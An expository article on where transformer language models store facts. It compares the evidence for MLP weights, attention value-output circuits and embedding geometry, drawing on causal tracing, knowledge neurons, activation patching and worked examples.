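# Where transformers store facts: attention circuits, MLP weights and embedding directions

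## What it means for a transformer to store a fact

Factual recall is a language model's ability to supply knowledge that its prompt does not contain. Given the words "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most large language models, continues with "France" without consulting a database. Training has stored the fact somewhere in the model's parameters, the numbers (billions in a large model) that stay fixed while the model runs. Researchers disagree about which parameters hold it. The main candidates are the feed-forward layers, the attention heads and the vectors that represent words.

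Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and answer, such as (Eiffel Tower, country, France). *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) uses this example and lists two kinds of wrong answer that a model might also favour: other things associated with the tower (Paris, iron, Gustave) and other countries (Pakistan, China, Sudan). The format works best when a subject and relation have exactly one answer, as "country" does for a landmark; "a city in France" has many. Researchers judge whether a model knows a triple by its behaviour, but their criteria differ. *Summing Up The Facts* accepted an answer among the ten highest-scoring candidates, while *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) kept only prompts on which the model ranked the right answer first.

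### From prompt to answer

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 entries. Names often split into several tokens. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, needs four for "Colosseum", according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a browser tool for looking inside such models. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of d numbers, in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. Training sets the values in this table, as it does every other parameter.

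The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. If one leaves out normalisation and constant terms, the vector x at token position i changes in each layer as follows:

x_i (after the layer) = x_i (before the layer) + a_i + m_i

Here a_i is the output of attention and m_i is the output of the feed-forward part. Each layer only adds to the running vector, although it can cancel something by adding its negative. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. Its value after a given layer is a hidden state.

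Attention is the only operation that moves information from one token position to another. Each attention layer contains many heads that run in parallel, and the output of one head at position i is a weighted sum over source positions j:

h_i = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

The weights A_ij add up to one and set how much the head attends to each source. A mask sets them to zero for positions later than i, so information flows only from left to right. The matrix W_V compresses the source vector into a small space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, and W_O expands the result back to full width. Their product W_O W_V is the head's value-output circuit, or OV circuit. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head attends is separable from what it writes, since other matrices determine the weights A. When a head at the end of the prompt attends to "Tower", the fixed matrix W_O W_V determines what it adds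 there, and could in principle turn a direction that represents the Eiffel Tower into one that makes "France" more likely.

The feed-forward part, usually called the MLP (for multilayer perceptron), handles each position separately. Its output is a sum over neurons:

m = Σ_k n_k(x) v_k

The number n_k(x) is the activation of neuron k on the incoming vector x, and v_k is a fixed output vector, one column of the MLP's second weight matrix. In GPT-2 the activation is σ(w_k · x), where w_k is the neuron's input vector and σ is a function that maps negative values to roughly zero. Many current models use a gated version, n_k(x) = (a_k · x) σ(g_k · x), which has two input vectors per neuron. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this as its standard form. The sum over output vectors stays the same. The simplest way to store the example would be one neuron that activates on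 the Eiffel Tower and has an output vector pointing towards "France".

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns x, the final vector at the end of the prompt, into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The logit of "France" is the dot product u_France · x, where u_France is that token's row of the matrix, and a softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Because x is a sum and the dot product is linear (up to a normalisation factor), the logit splits into separate contributions from every head and every MLP. This split is called direct logit attribution. Chughtai and colleagues extend it by splitting each head's output, which is itself a sum over source positions, to measure how much of the head's contribution to the "France" logit came from the subject's tokens and how much from the words "country of".

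The usual account of recall comes from experiments in which Geva and colleagues blocked parts of GPT-2 and GPT-J. In this account, early and middle layers gather many attributes of the subject in the hidden state at its last token, here "Tower". This process is called subject enrichment. Attention heads in later layers then select the attribute that fits the relation and carry it to the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

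Lincroft and colleagues use the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to intermediate hidden states, while Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct processes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". At "Tower", after layer 20, "France" ranks first and "Paris" third. The attention mask prevents that position from receiving information from later words, so "France" ranks first there without any influence from the phrase "is in the city of".

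### Superposition

A hidden state that carries France, Paris, iron and Gustave at once needs a direction for each, but a space of d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions. Models appear to get around this limit by using directions that are nearly perpendicular. For example, suppose "in France" and "made of iron" are represented by vectors p and q, each of length 1, with a dot product of 0.1, which puts them about 84 degrees apart. The hidden state for an iron bridge in Japan contains q but not p, so a component that measures it along p gets 0.1 instead of zero. For the Eiffel Tower, which has both features, the same measurement gives 1.1. A neuron that responds only above 0.5 tells the two cases apart and discards the error. But if fifty unrelated features were active together, each adding 0.1 to the measurement, the error would reach 5, five times the signal from p itself.

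Packing more features into a space than it has dimensions is called superposition, and the small errors are called interference. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced superposition by training small networks to compress five features into two dimensions. When all the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. As the features became rarer, it represented more of them, at oblique angles, because rare features are seldom active together. In large models, even random directions overlap little. Two random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, or 0.016 when d is 4,096, and the LessWrong post *how much superposition is there* concludes that deliberate arrangement can hardly improve on random placement at realistic sizes.

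Associations can share a weight matrix in the same way. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, write such a matrix as a sum over subjects, W = Σ_s u_s e_sᵀ, where e_s is the vector for subject s and u_s the vector for its answer. Multiplying W by the vector for the Eiffel Tower gives

W e_Tower = u_France (e_Tower · e_Tower) + Σ_s≠Tower u_s (e_s · e_Tower)

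If the vectors have length 1, the first term is u_France. The rest is interference from every other stored pair, and it stays small as long as the subject vectors are nearly perpendicular. A matrix or MLP that works like this is an associative memory. W alone stores the pairing of tower and country, and the vectors can be random.

### Four tests of "stored in"

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) opens with the question "Where does a large language model store its facts?" The architecture alone does not determine the answer. Nichani and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can recall every fact in a synthetic set with the associations stored in either its attention matrices or its MLP, so two models that behave identically may store the facts in different places. The terms also lack settled definitions. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs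 Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) say that "retrieval" could mean a gradual build-up over many layers or the single point at which a hidden state becomes rich enough to yield the answer. "Stored in" is similarly ambiguous, and researchers have used at least four different tests for it.

One test of whether part of a transformer stores a fact is whether the answer can be read from that part. Researchers can check this with the logit lens, direct logit attribution or a linear probe, which is a small map trained to predict the answer from a hidden state. By Garcia and colleagues' exact definition, an MLP stores a set of facts if, for every subject vector it receives, its output has a larger dot product with the right answer's vector than with any other answer's. An MLP can meet this standard on its own and still be of little use to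 the model. When Garcia and colleagues placed frozen MLPs inside a one-layer transformer, recall lagged until the right answer's dot product was larger than the others by a clear margin, because attention delivers only a noisy copy of the subject vector. Reading an answer from a hidden state also doesn't show that the fact is stored there. "France" can be read from the hidden state at "Tower" after layer 20, but the model computes that state afresh on every run, so the parameters that put "France" there must be earlier in the model.

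To test whether recall fails without a component, researchers usually ablate it, which means overwriting its output with something uninformative. Zero is the simplest replacement, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for the model. Alternatives include the component's average output, its output on another prompt, and a constant chosen to do the least damage. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that the result can depend on the replacement, the measure of damage, and the set of prompts used to compute the average.

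Activation patching is related to ablation but more controlled. The experimenter runs the model on one prompt, saves an internal activation, and inserts it into a run on a second prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that the pair of prompts determines what the experiment can detect. Swapping between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" finds components that process the landmark, while swapping "city of" for "country of" finds those that select the attribute. Inserting activations from the altered prompt into the original run shows which components are necessary for the answer, and the reverse shows which are sufficient to restore it. Causal tracing, the method of Meng and colleagues, is of the second kind. If either of two heads suffices for the answer, disturbing one has no effect, so both look unnecessary. If the answer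 requires both, restoring one has no effect, so neither looks sufficient. Real models contain backup heads that take over when others fail, and in one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, these heads compensated for about 70% of the loss.

Patching and ablation can disagree even without backups. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves this for an idealised network whose components' contributions add up. As an example with invented numbers, suppose two heads determine the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". On the Colosseum prompt each contributes −1, so the total is −2 and the model answers "Rome". On the Eiffel Tower prompt each contributes +2. Copying one head's output from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run raises the total to +1, which flips the answer to "Paris". Deleting that head instead gives a total of −1,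 so the answer is still "Rome". Patching measures the difference between a head's contributions on two prompts, while ablation measures its contribution on one, and neither quantity bounds the other.

If disabling a component makes a model fail to recall a fact, that is weak evidence that the component stores the fact. Cutting every attention link to "Tower" would ruin the answer because the end of the prompt would lose access to the subject, even though the links themselves contain nothing about France.

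One way to test whether a fact is stored in a particular place is to change an activation or a parameter there and see whether the model's answer changes. Lincroft and colleagues copy the layer-20 activation at "Tower" into the last token of "Colosseum", and the model then outputs Paris as the Colosseum's city. They add that this does not show that the information is stored only there. Changing the weights is closer to a test of storage, because the change affects every later run, while an activation patch lasts for only one. Meng and colleagues therefore followed their tracing with edits to the weights of one MLP layer. But an edit may work by overriding a fact stored elsewhere. Hase and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that causal tracing results barely predict where editing succeeds.

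The most demanding test of whether a component stores a model's facts is whether replacing that component alone replaces the whole set. So far the clearest results come from small transformers trained on synthetic facts. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) replaced a model's MLP with one that held different facts and got the new answers more than 99% of the time. They had first removed the transformer's residual connections and frozen its value and output matrices, so that attention could only pass vectors along and those matrices could not learn any facts. The result therefore shows what an MLP can do more than what it does in an ordinary model. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) instead kept a trained MLP frozen and rewrote the subject embeddings to encode new random facts.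 The old MLP then gave many of the new answers without further training. So the MLP passes the test in one small model, and the embedding table passes it in another.

### Three views, and two meanings of "embedding"

On the MLP view, the weights of the feed-forward layers map a subject's vector to its attributes. On the attention view, OV circuits themselves map subjects to attributes, so a head supplies part of the answer as it moves information. Both views treat some component as an associative memory. The embedding view describes a geometric memory, in which the arrangement of the vectors stores the facts. A subject's vector is partly a sum of the vectors for its attributes, and the rest of the network only has to pick out the one that fits the relation.

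How far the embedding view conflicts with the other two depends on which vectors it is about. Elhage and colleagues note that people often call residual stream vectors at any layer "embeddings". If the word means a row of the input embedding table, the view is a claim about parameters and competes directly with the other two. If it means the hidden state at "Tower" twenty layers in, then MLPs and attention heads in earlier layers helped compute that vector, and the fact may well have come from their weights. The input table has no single row for a landmark whose name takes several tokens, so later layers have to assemble a vector for the Eiffel Tower as a whole. In five pretrained models, Ravfogel and colleagues could decode some attributes from the input embeddings of a subject's last token, and considerably more from its hidden states in the middle and later layers.

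## The view that facts are stored in MLP weights

Most of the weights in a transformer's layers belong to the MLPs. In a standard layer with hidden states of d dimensions, attention uses four d × d matrices, for a total of 4d² parameters. The MLP usually has 4d neurons, each with an input vector and an output vector of length d, for a total of 8d². The MLPs therefore have about twice as many parameters that could store facts as the attention heads do. This is a reason to look for facts in the MLPs, but it doesn't show that training stores them there. The claim changed during the main experiments, which date from 2020 to 2023. Researchers first looked for facts in single neurons and later in blocks of several layers.

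### Neurons as keys and values

Geva, Schuster and colleagues introduced the view's vocabulary in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020). They call a neuron's input vector its key, because it detects a pattern in the hidden state, and its output vector its value. The MLP's sum over neurons then nearly matches the formula for a neural memory, an earlier design in which a network compares its input with a list of keys and returns a weighted average of the paired values. The weights in this average add up to one, so more weight on one key leaves less for the others, whereas each key in an MLP acts independently and many neurons can add their values at once.

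The formula fits an untrained network equally well, so it can't show that the weights store facts. To find out what the keys of a trained model respond to, Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 100 million tokens. They sampled ten of the 4,096 neurons in each layer, 160 in all. For each neuron, they computed the activation on every prefix of every training sentence ("I", "I love", "I love dogs") and kept the 25 prefixes with the highest activations. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. They labelled a pattern shallow if it was a repeated word or phrase and semantic if it was a shared topic.

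The annotators found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the retrieved texts fitted some pattern. One neuron in layer 1 responded most to texts ending in "substitutes", one in layer 6 to military texts ending in "base" or "bases", and one in layer 16 to texts about television shows. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9 and semantic patterns layers 10 to 16. The evidence is limited because only one person annotated each key, and the top 25 texts out of some 100 million are an extreme sample. A neuron whose highest activations come from texts about television may respond to something else at moderate activations, which are far more common.

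To see what the values promote, Geva and colleagues multiplied each output vector by the model's unembedding matrix to rank the roughly 270,000 tokens in its vocabulary. They checked whether the top token was the word that followed the neuron's strongest trigger text. In layers 1 to 10 the two almost never matched, perhaps because those layers represent words differently from the output. From layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% by chance. The clearest cases are stock phrases. For example, one neuron in layer 15 promotes "part", and 92% of its 50 strongest triggers continue with that word, as in "owing in large part".

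A single neuron rarely decides a layer's output. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any neuron in it. In 60% of the remaining cases, the shared top token was a common word such as "the" or "of". The patterns Geva and colleagues list are also phrases and topics, not facts about particular people or places. Their experiments established a format in which MLPs could store facts, but not whether MLPs do store them.

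### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for facts in this format. They used BERT, a model that fills in a blanked-out word from the text on both sides, and gave it prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is __". For each MLP neuron they calculated how much it contributed to the probability of the right answer. Let w̄ be the neuron's normal activation and P(w) the probability of "Dublin" when the experimenter sets the activation to w. The attribution score is

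Attr = w̄ ∫₀¹ P′(α w̄) dα

where P′ is the derivative of P. As α rises from 0 to 1, the neuron goes from silent to its normal level, and the integral adds up the effect on the answer. For a single neuron the result equals P(w̄) − P(0), the probability lost when that neuron falls silent. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps.

A neuron can score highly because it responds to the grammar of the prompt. To remove such neurons, "Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" repeated the calculation on several wordings of each fact, an average of nearly nine per relation. It kept the neurons with at least 20% of the highest score for each wording, then dropped any that did not recur in most wordings. The ParaRel dataset supplied 27,738 facts in 34 relations.

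The method found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, in a model with 36,864 MLP neurons. That figure is partly a choice, because Dai and colleagues adjusted the share of wordings in which a neuron had to appear until the average fell between two and five. The small overlap between the sets is more informative. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, and two with different relations shared only 0.09. When Dai and colleagues picked neurons by raw activation instead, facts with different relations shared 1.92.

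Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. Doing the same to neurons picked by raw activation changed the probability by less than 2% in either direction. The drop is not fully independent evidence, because the score used to pick the neurons already measures the effect of setting them to zero. About 70% of the answer's original probability also remains, and one would expect a much larger loss if these neurons were the only store of the fact.

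Dai and colleagues also tested the neurons on text from the web. Their average activation was 0.485 on texts that mention both the subject and the answer, with the answer blanked out, and 0.019 on texts that mention only the subject. The neurons for (Ireland, capital, Dublin) activated strongly on sentences that describe Dublin as the capital and weakly on tourist text that names both places. In a small editing experiment, the researchers subtracted the old answer's embedding from the neurons' output vectors and added eight times the new answer's embedding. The new answer became BERT's first choice in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons.

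All of these measurements come from the blank, the position where BERT predicts the answer, and most of the neurons lie in the top layers. The method can't show whether a neuron there retrieves "Dublin" from a representation of Ireland or strengthens an answer that earlier layers had already found.

### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to measure every token position. The method runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Seattle".

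1. In the clean run, the experimenter feeds in the prompt and saves every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings themselves, so the model loses much of its information about the subject and usually gives a wrong answer.
3. In the restored run, the experimenter corrupts the subject again but overwrites one hidden state, at one token and one layer, with the saved clean version. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

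Write P, P* and P*_h for the probability of "Seattle" in the three runs, where h is the restored hidden state. Then

total effect = P − P*

indirect effect of h = P*_h − P*

A large indirect effect means that restoring this one state recovers much of the answer's probability, even though the rest of the model received a damaged subject.

Meng and colleagues averaged these quantities over 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run, a total effect of about 18.6 percentage points. Hidden states in the last layers near the end of the prompt had strong effects, as expected, because the prediction comes from there. Hidden states in the middle layers at the last token of the subject also had strong effects, which was more surprising. Restoring only the hidden state after layer 15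 at that token recovered 8.7 points.

They then tested whether MLPs or attention produced the effect at this early site. Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer did almost nothing, so they restored ten consecutive layers of one kind at a time, in a model of 48 layers. At the last subject token, restoring ten MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring ten attention outputs recovered only 1.6. At the end of the prompt, restoring attention outputs had the larger effect.

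Meng and colleagues also tested whether the MLPs compute something or merely pass it along. They restored a clean hidden state at the last subject token while holding the later MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Clean states from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention in the same way made no such difference. So the middle MLPs must process a low-layer state before it can have its effect, whereas a higher-layer state already contains what they add.

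From this they proposed that middle-layer MLPs take in a representation of the subject and output its properties, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. Unlike Geva and colleagues, who assign a key and value to each neuron, they treat the MLP's whole second matrix as an associative memory, with the pattern of activations across all its neurons as the key. They also conjectured that any middle layer could hold any fact, and tested this by editing the weights of one middle layer.

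The traces of some individual facts differ from the average. For the maker of "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", not the last subject token, "Player". For the place where Madame de Montesson died, it was "Madame", so the model may have guessed France from the title without recalling anything about her. Meng and colleagues again found that MLPs at the last subject token played a large role in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion). But early attention at that token mattered more than in GPT-2 XL, and they suggested that attention parameters might store more of the facts in those models.

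Even if the averages hold, they don't show why the middle MLPs restore the answer, because noise on "Space Needle" destroys the subject's identity along with all the model's information about it. The MLPs might store the link to Seattle, or they might recognise the two words as the name of one landmark, which some later component then links to Seattle. Telling these apart requires examining what the MLPs add.

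### Fact Finding: MLPs as a lookup table

In *Fact Finding*, a series of five posts, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tried to reverse-engineer the lookup down to individual neurons. They chose a deliberately narrow task, in which they gave the open model Pythia 2.8B the names of 1,500 athletes and had it name each athlete's sport (baseball, basketball or American football). Each prompt began with one worked example, about golf. They kept only athletes for whom the model gave the right sport more than 50% probability.

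Names suit the purpose because a first name or surname alone usually doesn't identify a person. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but that doesn't mean someone called Michael Duncan does. The model has to combine the two tokens before it can look up facts about the person.

The team found three stages. In layers 0 and 1, attention heads bring the first name to the position of the surname, where the hidden state becomes roughly a sum of one vector for each name. MLP layers 2 to 6 turn this sum into a hidden state from which a linear map can read the sport. Later attention heads, especially one in layer 16, carry the sport to the end of the prompt.

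To test the last stage, they replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with a fixed linear readout at the surname. They built the readout without training, by multiplying that head's OV circuit by the unembedding rows for the three sports. Accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. When they applied the same readout to earlier hidden states, it reached about 90% accuracy by layer 6. They then removed the text before the name and replaced all attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with their averages. The remaining stack of MLPs still reached 94% accuracy with enough layers, and 85% when it stopped at layer 6.

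This is stronger evidence for the MLP view than the traces in GPT-2 XL, because attention was excluded. Only MLP weights acted on the two name vectors, and the sport became readable as the vectors passed through them. But some names, presumably rare ones, already carry information about the sport in their own vectors, so the MLPs don't supply all of it. When Google DeepMind trained a probe on the summed name vectors before the lookup, the probe was right about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

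The team then tried to explain how the five layers perform the lookup. The simplest hypothesis was that single neurons detect whole names. A neuron that computes

ReLU(is_Michael + is_Jordan − 1)

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, outputs 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Smith or Keith Jordan. One neuron per athlete would be wasteful, so the hypothesis let each neuron serve several. A neuron for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would also respond to "Tim Jordan", but every athlete would have many neurons in different combinations, and the errors would mostly cancel.

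Three predictions of this hypothesis failed. One was that the five layers would work without one another's outputs, since each neuron would read the name and write the facts directly, but cutting the connections between the layers did significant damage. Another was that the same neurons would matter for every fact about a person. The team silenced neurons one at a time, tested nine facts about Michael Jordan, and found almost no correlation between the neurons that mattered for different facts. The one moderate correlation was between the year of his NBA draft and the year of an Olympic Games.

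The third prediction concerned where the model combines the two names. For a first name A and a surname B, the team measured

E(A and B) − E(B without A) − E(A without B) + E(neither)

where E is the average activation over names of each kind. The quantity is zero if a neuron simply adds up evidence from the two names, and 1 for the ideal neuron above. If the hypothesis were right, the neurons that feed the readout would do this combining themselves. In the median case, they accounted for only about 23% of the combined signal. The rest had passed through intermediate steps.

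Under the second hypothesis, early layers would scramble each pair of names into a nearly unique code, so that Michael Jordan and Michael Smith no longer looked alike, and later layers would map the codes to sports. The scrambling would contain no information about sport, so a probe for sport should fail until the later layers. But the probe's accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. Early MLPs also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, which pure scrambling would not do. They broke up the additive structure of the names, however, as the hypothesis predicted. A looser version, in which early layers partly scramble the names and partly map them to sports, fits the results but is hard to refute.

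One neuron in layer 5 was partly interpretable. It responded more to baseball players than to others, and replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But on Wikipedia text, it also responded to the word "External" in the heading "External Links".

Nanda and colleagues concluded that these layers may contain little more structure to find. No rule connects the name Michael Jordan with basketball, so a model has to memorise the pairing. A compressed table of such arbitrary pairings needn't have meaningful intermediate steps. They recommended treating the early MLPs as a lookup table and studying the vectors it produces, which they call multi-token embeddings. The finding is evidence that facts are stored across a group of MLP layers rather than in single neurons, at least for this one kind of fact.

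### Do the neurons hold facts or patterns of wording?

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, argue that MLPs store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge. They applied the search for knowledge neurons to grammar, using sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", where "that" would be wrong. In BERT they found two neurons, one for singular and one for plural. The plural neuron appeared for every noun paired with "these" or "those". Silencing it also made other plural words, such as "two" and "several", less likely, although the search had not used them. By the measures that Dai and colleagues had used for facts, grammar was about as localised as facts were, and in the same top layers.

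The plural neuron did not follow the grammatical rule exactly. Silencing it also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can go with a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but more often goes with plurals. Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neuron tracks which words occur together, and they suspect the same of neurons for facts. A model trained on text where "Ireland" often appears near "Dublin" could have neurons that make "Dublin" more likely after "Ireland" without this amounting to knowledge.

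They also found that silencing the neurons rarely changed the model's choice. For grammar, it overturned at most 5.2% of predictions. For facts, they cite an evaluation in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. When they repeated causal tracing on grammatical prompts, they could no longer separate an early MLP site from a late attention site, and many traces of individual facts didn't show the separation either. Edits to MLP weights also generalised poorly. After an edit changed the capital of Canada to Rome, GPT-2 XL still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy".

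Defenders can accept much of this. MLPs can store both grammar and facts, and Geva and colleagues had already found both shallow and semantic patterns in them. An associative memory would also be expected to fail at reversing a fact, because a memory with "Canada" as its key returns an answer for Canada and nothing for "Rome", which is a different key. Meng and colleagues had noted that GPT stores the two directions separately and that changing both takes two edits. "Italy" was also still a true answer for Rome. Niu and colleagues count a stored fact as knowledge only if it survives reversal and the substitution of synonyms. That condition is unnecessary for someone who only wants to know which weights turn "Canada" into "Ottawa".

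The small effect of silencing a few neurons has a similar explanation. If hundreds of neurons contribute to each output, removing four should weaken an answer without usually changing it. But this explanation is inconsistent with the claim that made knowledge neurons attractive, that a handful of them hold a fact. It also makes the view harder to test, because silencing thousands of neurons will damage much else.

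The objection that the neurons respond to wording is the hardest to settle with the original data. Dai and colleagues kept only neurons that recurred across several wordings, which excludes those tied to a single phrase. But the web texts that most strongly activated the Dublin neurons contained the word "capital", so the neurons may respond partly to that word. Evidence from arithmetic suggests that MLP neurons need not depend on surface form. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave Llama-3 models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code, and found a small set of neurons common to all three. When a model solved a calculation in one format but not another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of addition and subtraction errors. Arithmetic follows rules,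 however, and models may be less likely to develop such shared neurons for isolated facts.

None of these replies addresses the unstable traces. They also leave unresolved a disagreement about which layers store facts, part of which Niu and colleagues point out. Dai and colleagues found their neurons in the top layers of BERT, Meng and colleagues emphasise the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, and the sport each athlete plays emerged in early layers of Pythia. Some of the difference comes from the method, because the BERT neurons were found at the position of the answer, where late layers finish the prediction, while the other two results come from the position of the subject. The difference between early and middle layers at the subject has no equally simple explanation, though the models and the kinds of fact differ.

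### The view in 2025 and 2026

*Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) extends the search for individual neurons to models that handle images as well as text. It judges a set of neurons by how far silencing them suppresses the target fact and how well other facts survive. A method can easily do well on the second measure alone by picking neurons that have little to do with any particular fact. This is probably why an earlier method tested in the paper preserved other knowledge best but suppressed the target less.

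The key-value reading remains a standard description of the MLP. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of the layer. It compares the MLP's own neurons with sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to break a model's activations into readable features, and finds the neurons almost as easy to interpret. This supports the key-value reading, but a readable neuron may detect a topic or phrase rather than a fact.

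More recently, researchers have built fact-storing MLPs instead of analyzing trained ones. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) credit earlier studies with identifying the crucial role of MLPs but call the storage mechanism unclear, so they wrote chosen facts directly into an MLP's weights. The same research group stated the view in its most general form in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, July 2026), describing a transformer's MLP as "naturally a Hebbian memory".

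The name refers to the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that connections between nerve cells strengthen when the cells are active together. The simplest Hebbian memory is the associative memory W described earlier, which stores each pair by adding the product of its two vectors to the weights. Garcia and colleagues use the idea to calculate an MLP's weights from a list of facts by formula, without training, and they prove that the resulting MLP stores facts at the best possible rate. On this account, the link between the Eiffel Tower and France can be spread across the whole layer, in weights that also hold thousands of other pairs, so the Eiffel Tower doesn't need its own neuron.

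## The view that facts are encoded in attention value-output circuits

A transformer without MLP layers can store what it learns only in its attention weights and its embedding and unembedding matrices. Elhage and colleagues studied small models of this kind, partly because they had made little progress in understanding MLPs. They found that multiplying out a head's weights produces a table of associations between tokens. The view that OV circuits map subjects to answers builds on this finding.

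### One head as a table of tokens

Take a model with a single attention layer and no MLP. Let t_j be a vector with a 1 in token j's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. Let W_E be the embedding matrix, written with one column per token, so that x_j = W_E t_j. After the attention layer, and leaving out normalisation, the vector at position i is

x_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij W_O^h W_V^h x_j

where h runs over the heads. Multiplying by the unembedding matrix W_U and replacing each x with W_E t gives the logits:

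logits_i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij (W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E) t_j

The first term depends only on the current token, so it can only capture which tokens tend to follow it, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The matrix in brackets has one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary, so a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives it 2.5 billion entries. Multiplying it by t_j selects the column for token j, which lists how much the head would add to the score of each possible next token if it attended only to token j. If "Eiffel Tower" were a single token, a head could store its country as a large number in the France row of the Eiffel Tower column.

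The attention weights A depend on the whole prompt, because the weights across all source tokens must sum to one. Elhage and colleagues separate A from the table with a thought experiment in which they run the model once, save the attention weights, and hold them fixed in a second run. The logits are then a linear function of the input tokens, and the table gives each head's contribution exactly.

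### Skip-trigrams and the errors they cause

In a one-layer model, each association involves a source token somewhere earlier in the text, the current token and a possible next token. Elhage and colleagues call this a skip-trigram. In one example they found in the weights, "Israel" earlier in the text and "K" as the current token make "nes" more likely. Israel's parliament is the Knesset, so here attention weights hold something close to a fact. However, most of the model's capacity was used for simpler behaviour. About ten of its twelve heads mainly copied, raising the score of whatever token they attended to.

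A head stores a skip-trigram in two separate parts. One sets how strongly the current token attends to the source, and the other sets what the source adds to the scores. If a head makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at", both effects come from the table's column for "keep", so the head also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The current token can scale the whole column up or down but can't change which entries are largest.

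The same limit applies to facts. A column for the Eiffel Tower might raise both "France" and "Paris". The prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of" and "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" both end in "of", so in a one-layer model the head would treat them almost identically. The model needs more evidence to choose between the two answers, which the words "country" and "city" can supply.

Wong (2025), in *Paying Attention to Facts*, gives a worked example with three people and two relations. Astrid was born in Singapore and lives in Malaysia. Bernard was born and lives in Singapore, and Colin was born and lives in Malaysia. Each name and relation is one token, and a single head always divides its attention equally between the two. Its table contains these scores:

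| Token attended to | Malaysia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Astrid | 0 | 0 |
| Bernard | 0 | 4 |
| Colin | 4 | 0 |
| born_in | 0 | 2 |
| lives_in | 2 | 0 |

For "Colin born_in", adding half of each row gives Malaysia a score of 2 and Singapore a score of 1, so the model correctly answers Malaysia. For "Astrid born_in", the scores are 0 and 1, so it answers Singapore. The model gets all six answers right without an MLP.

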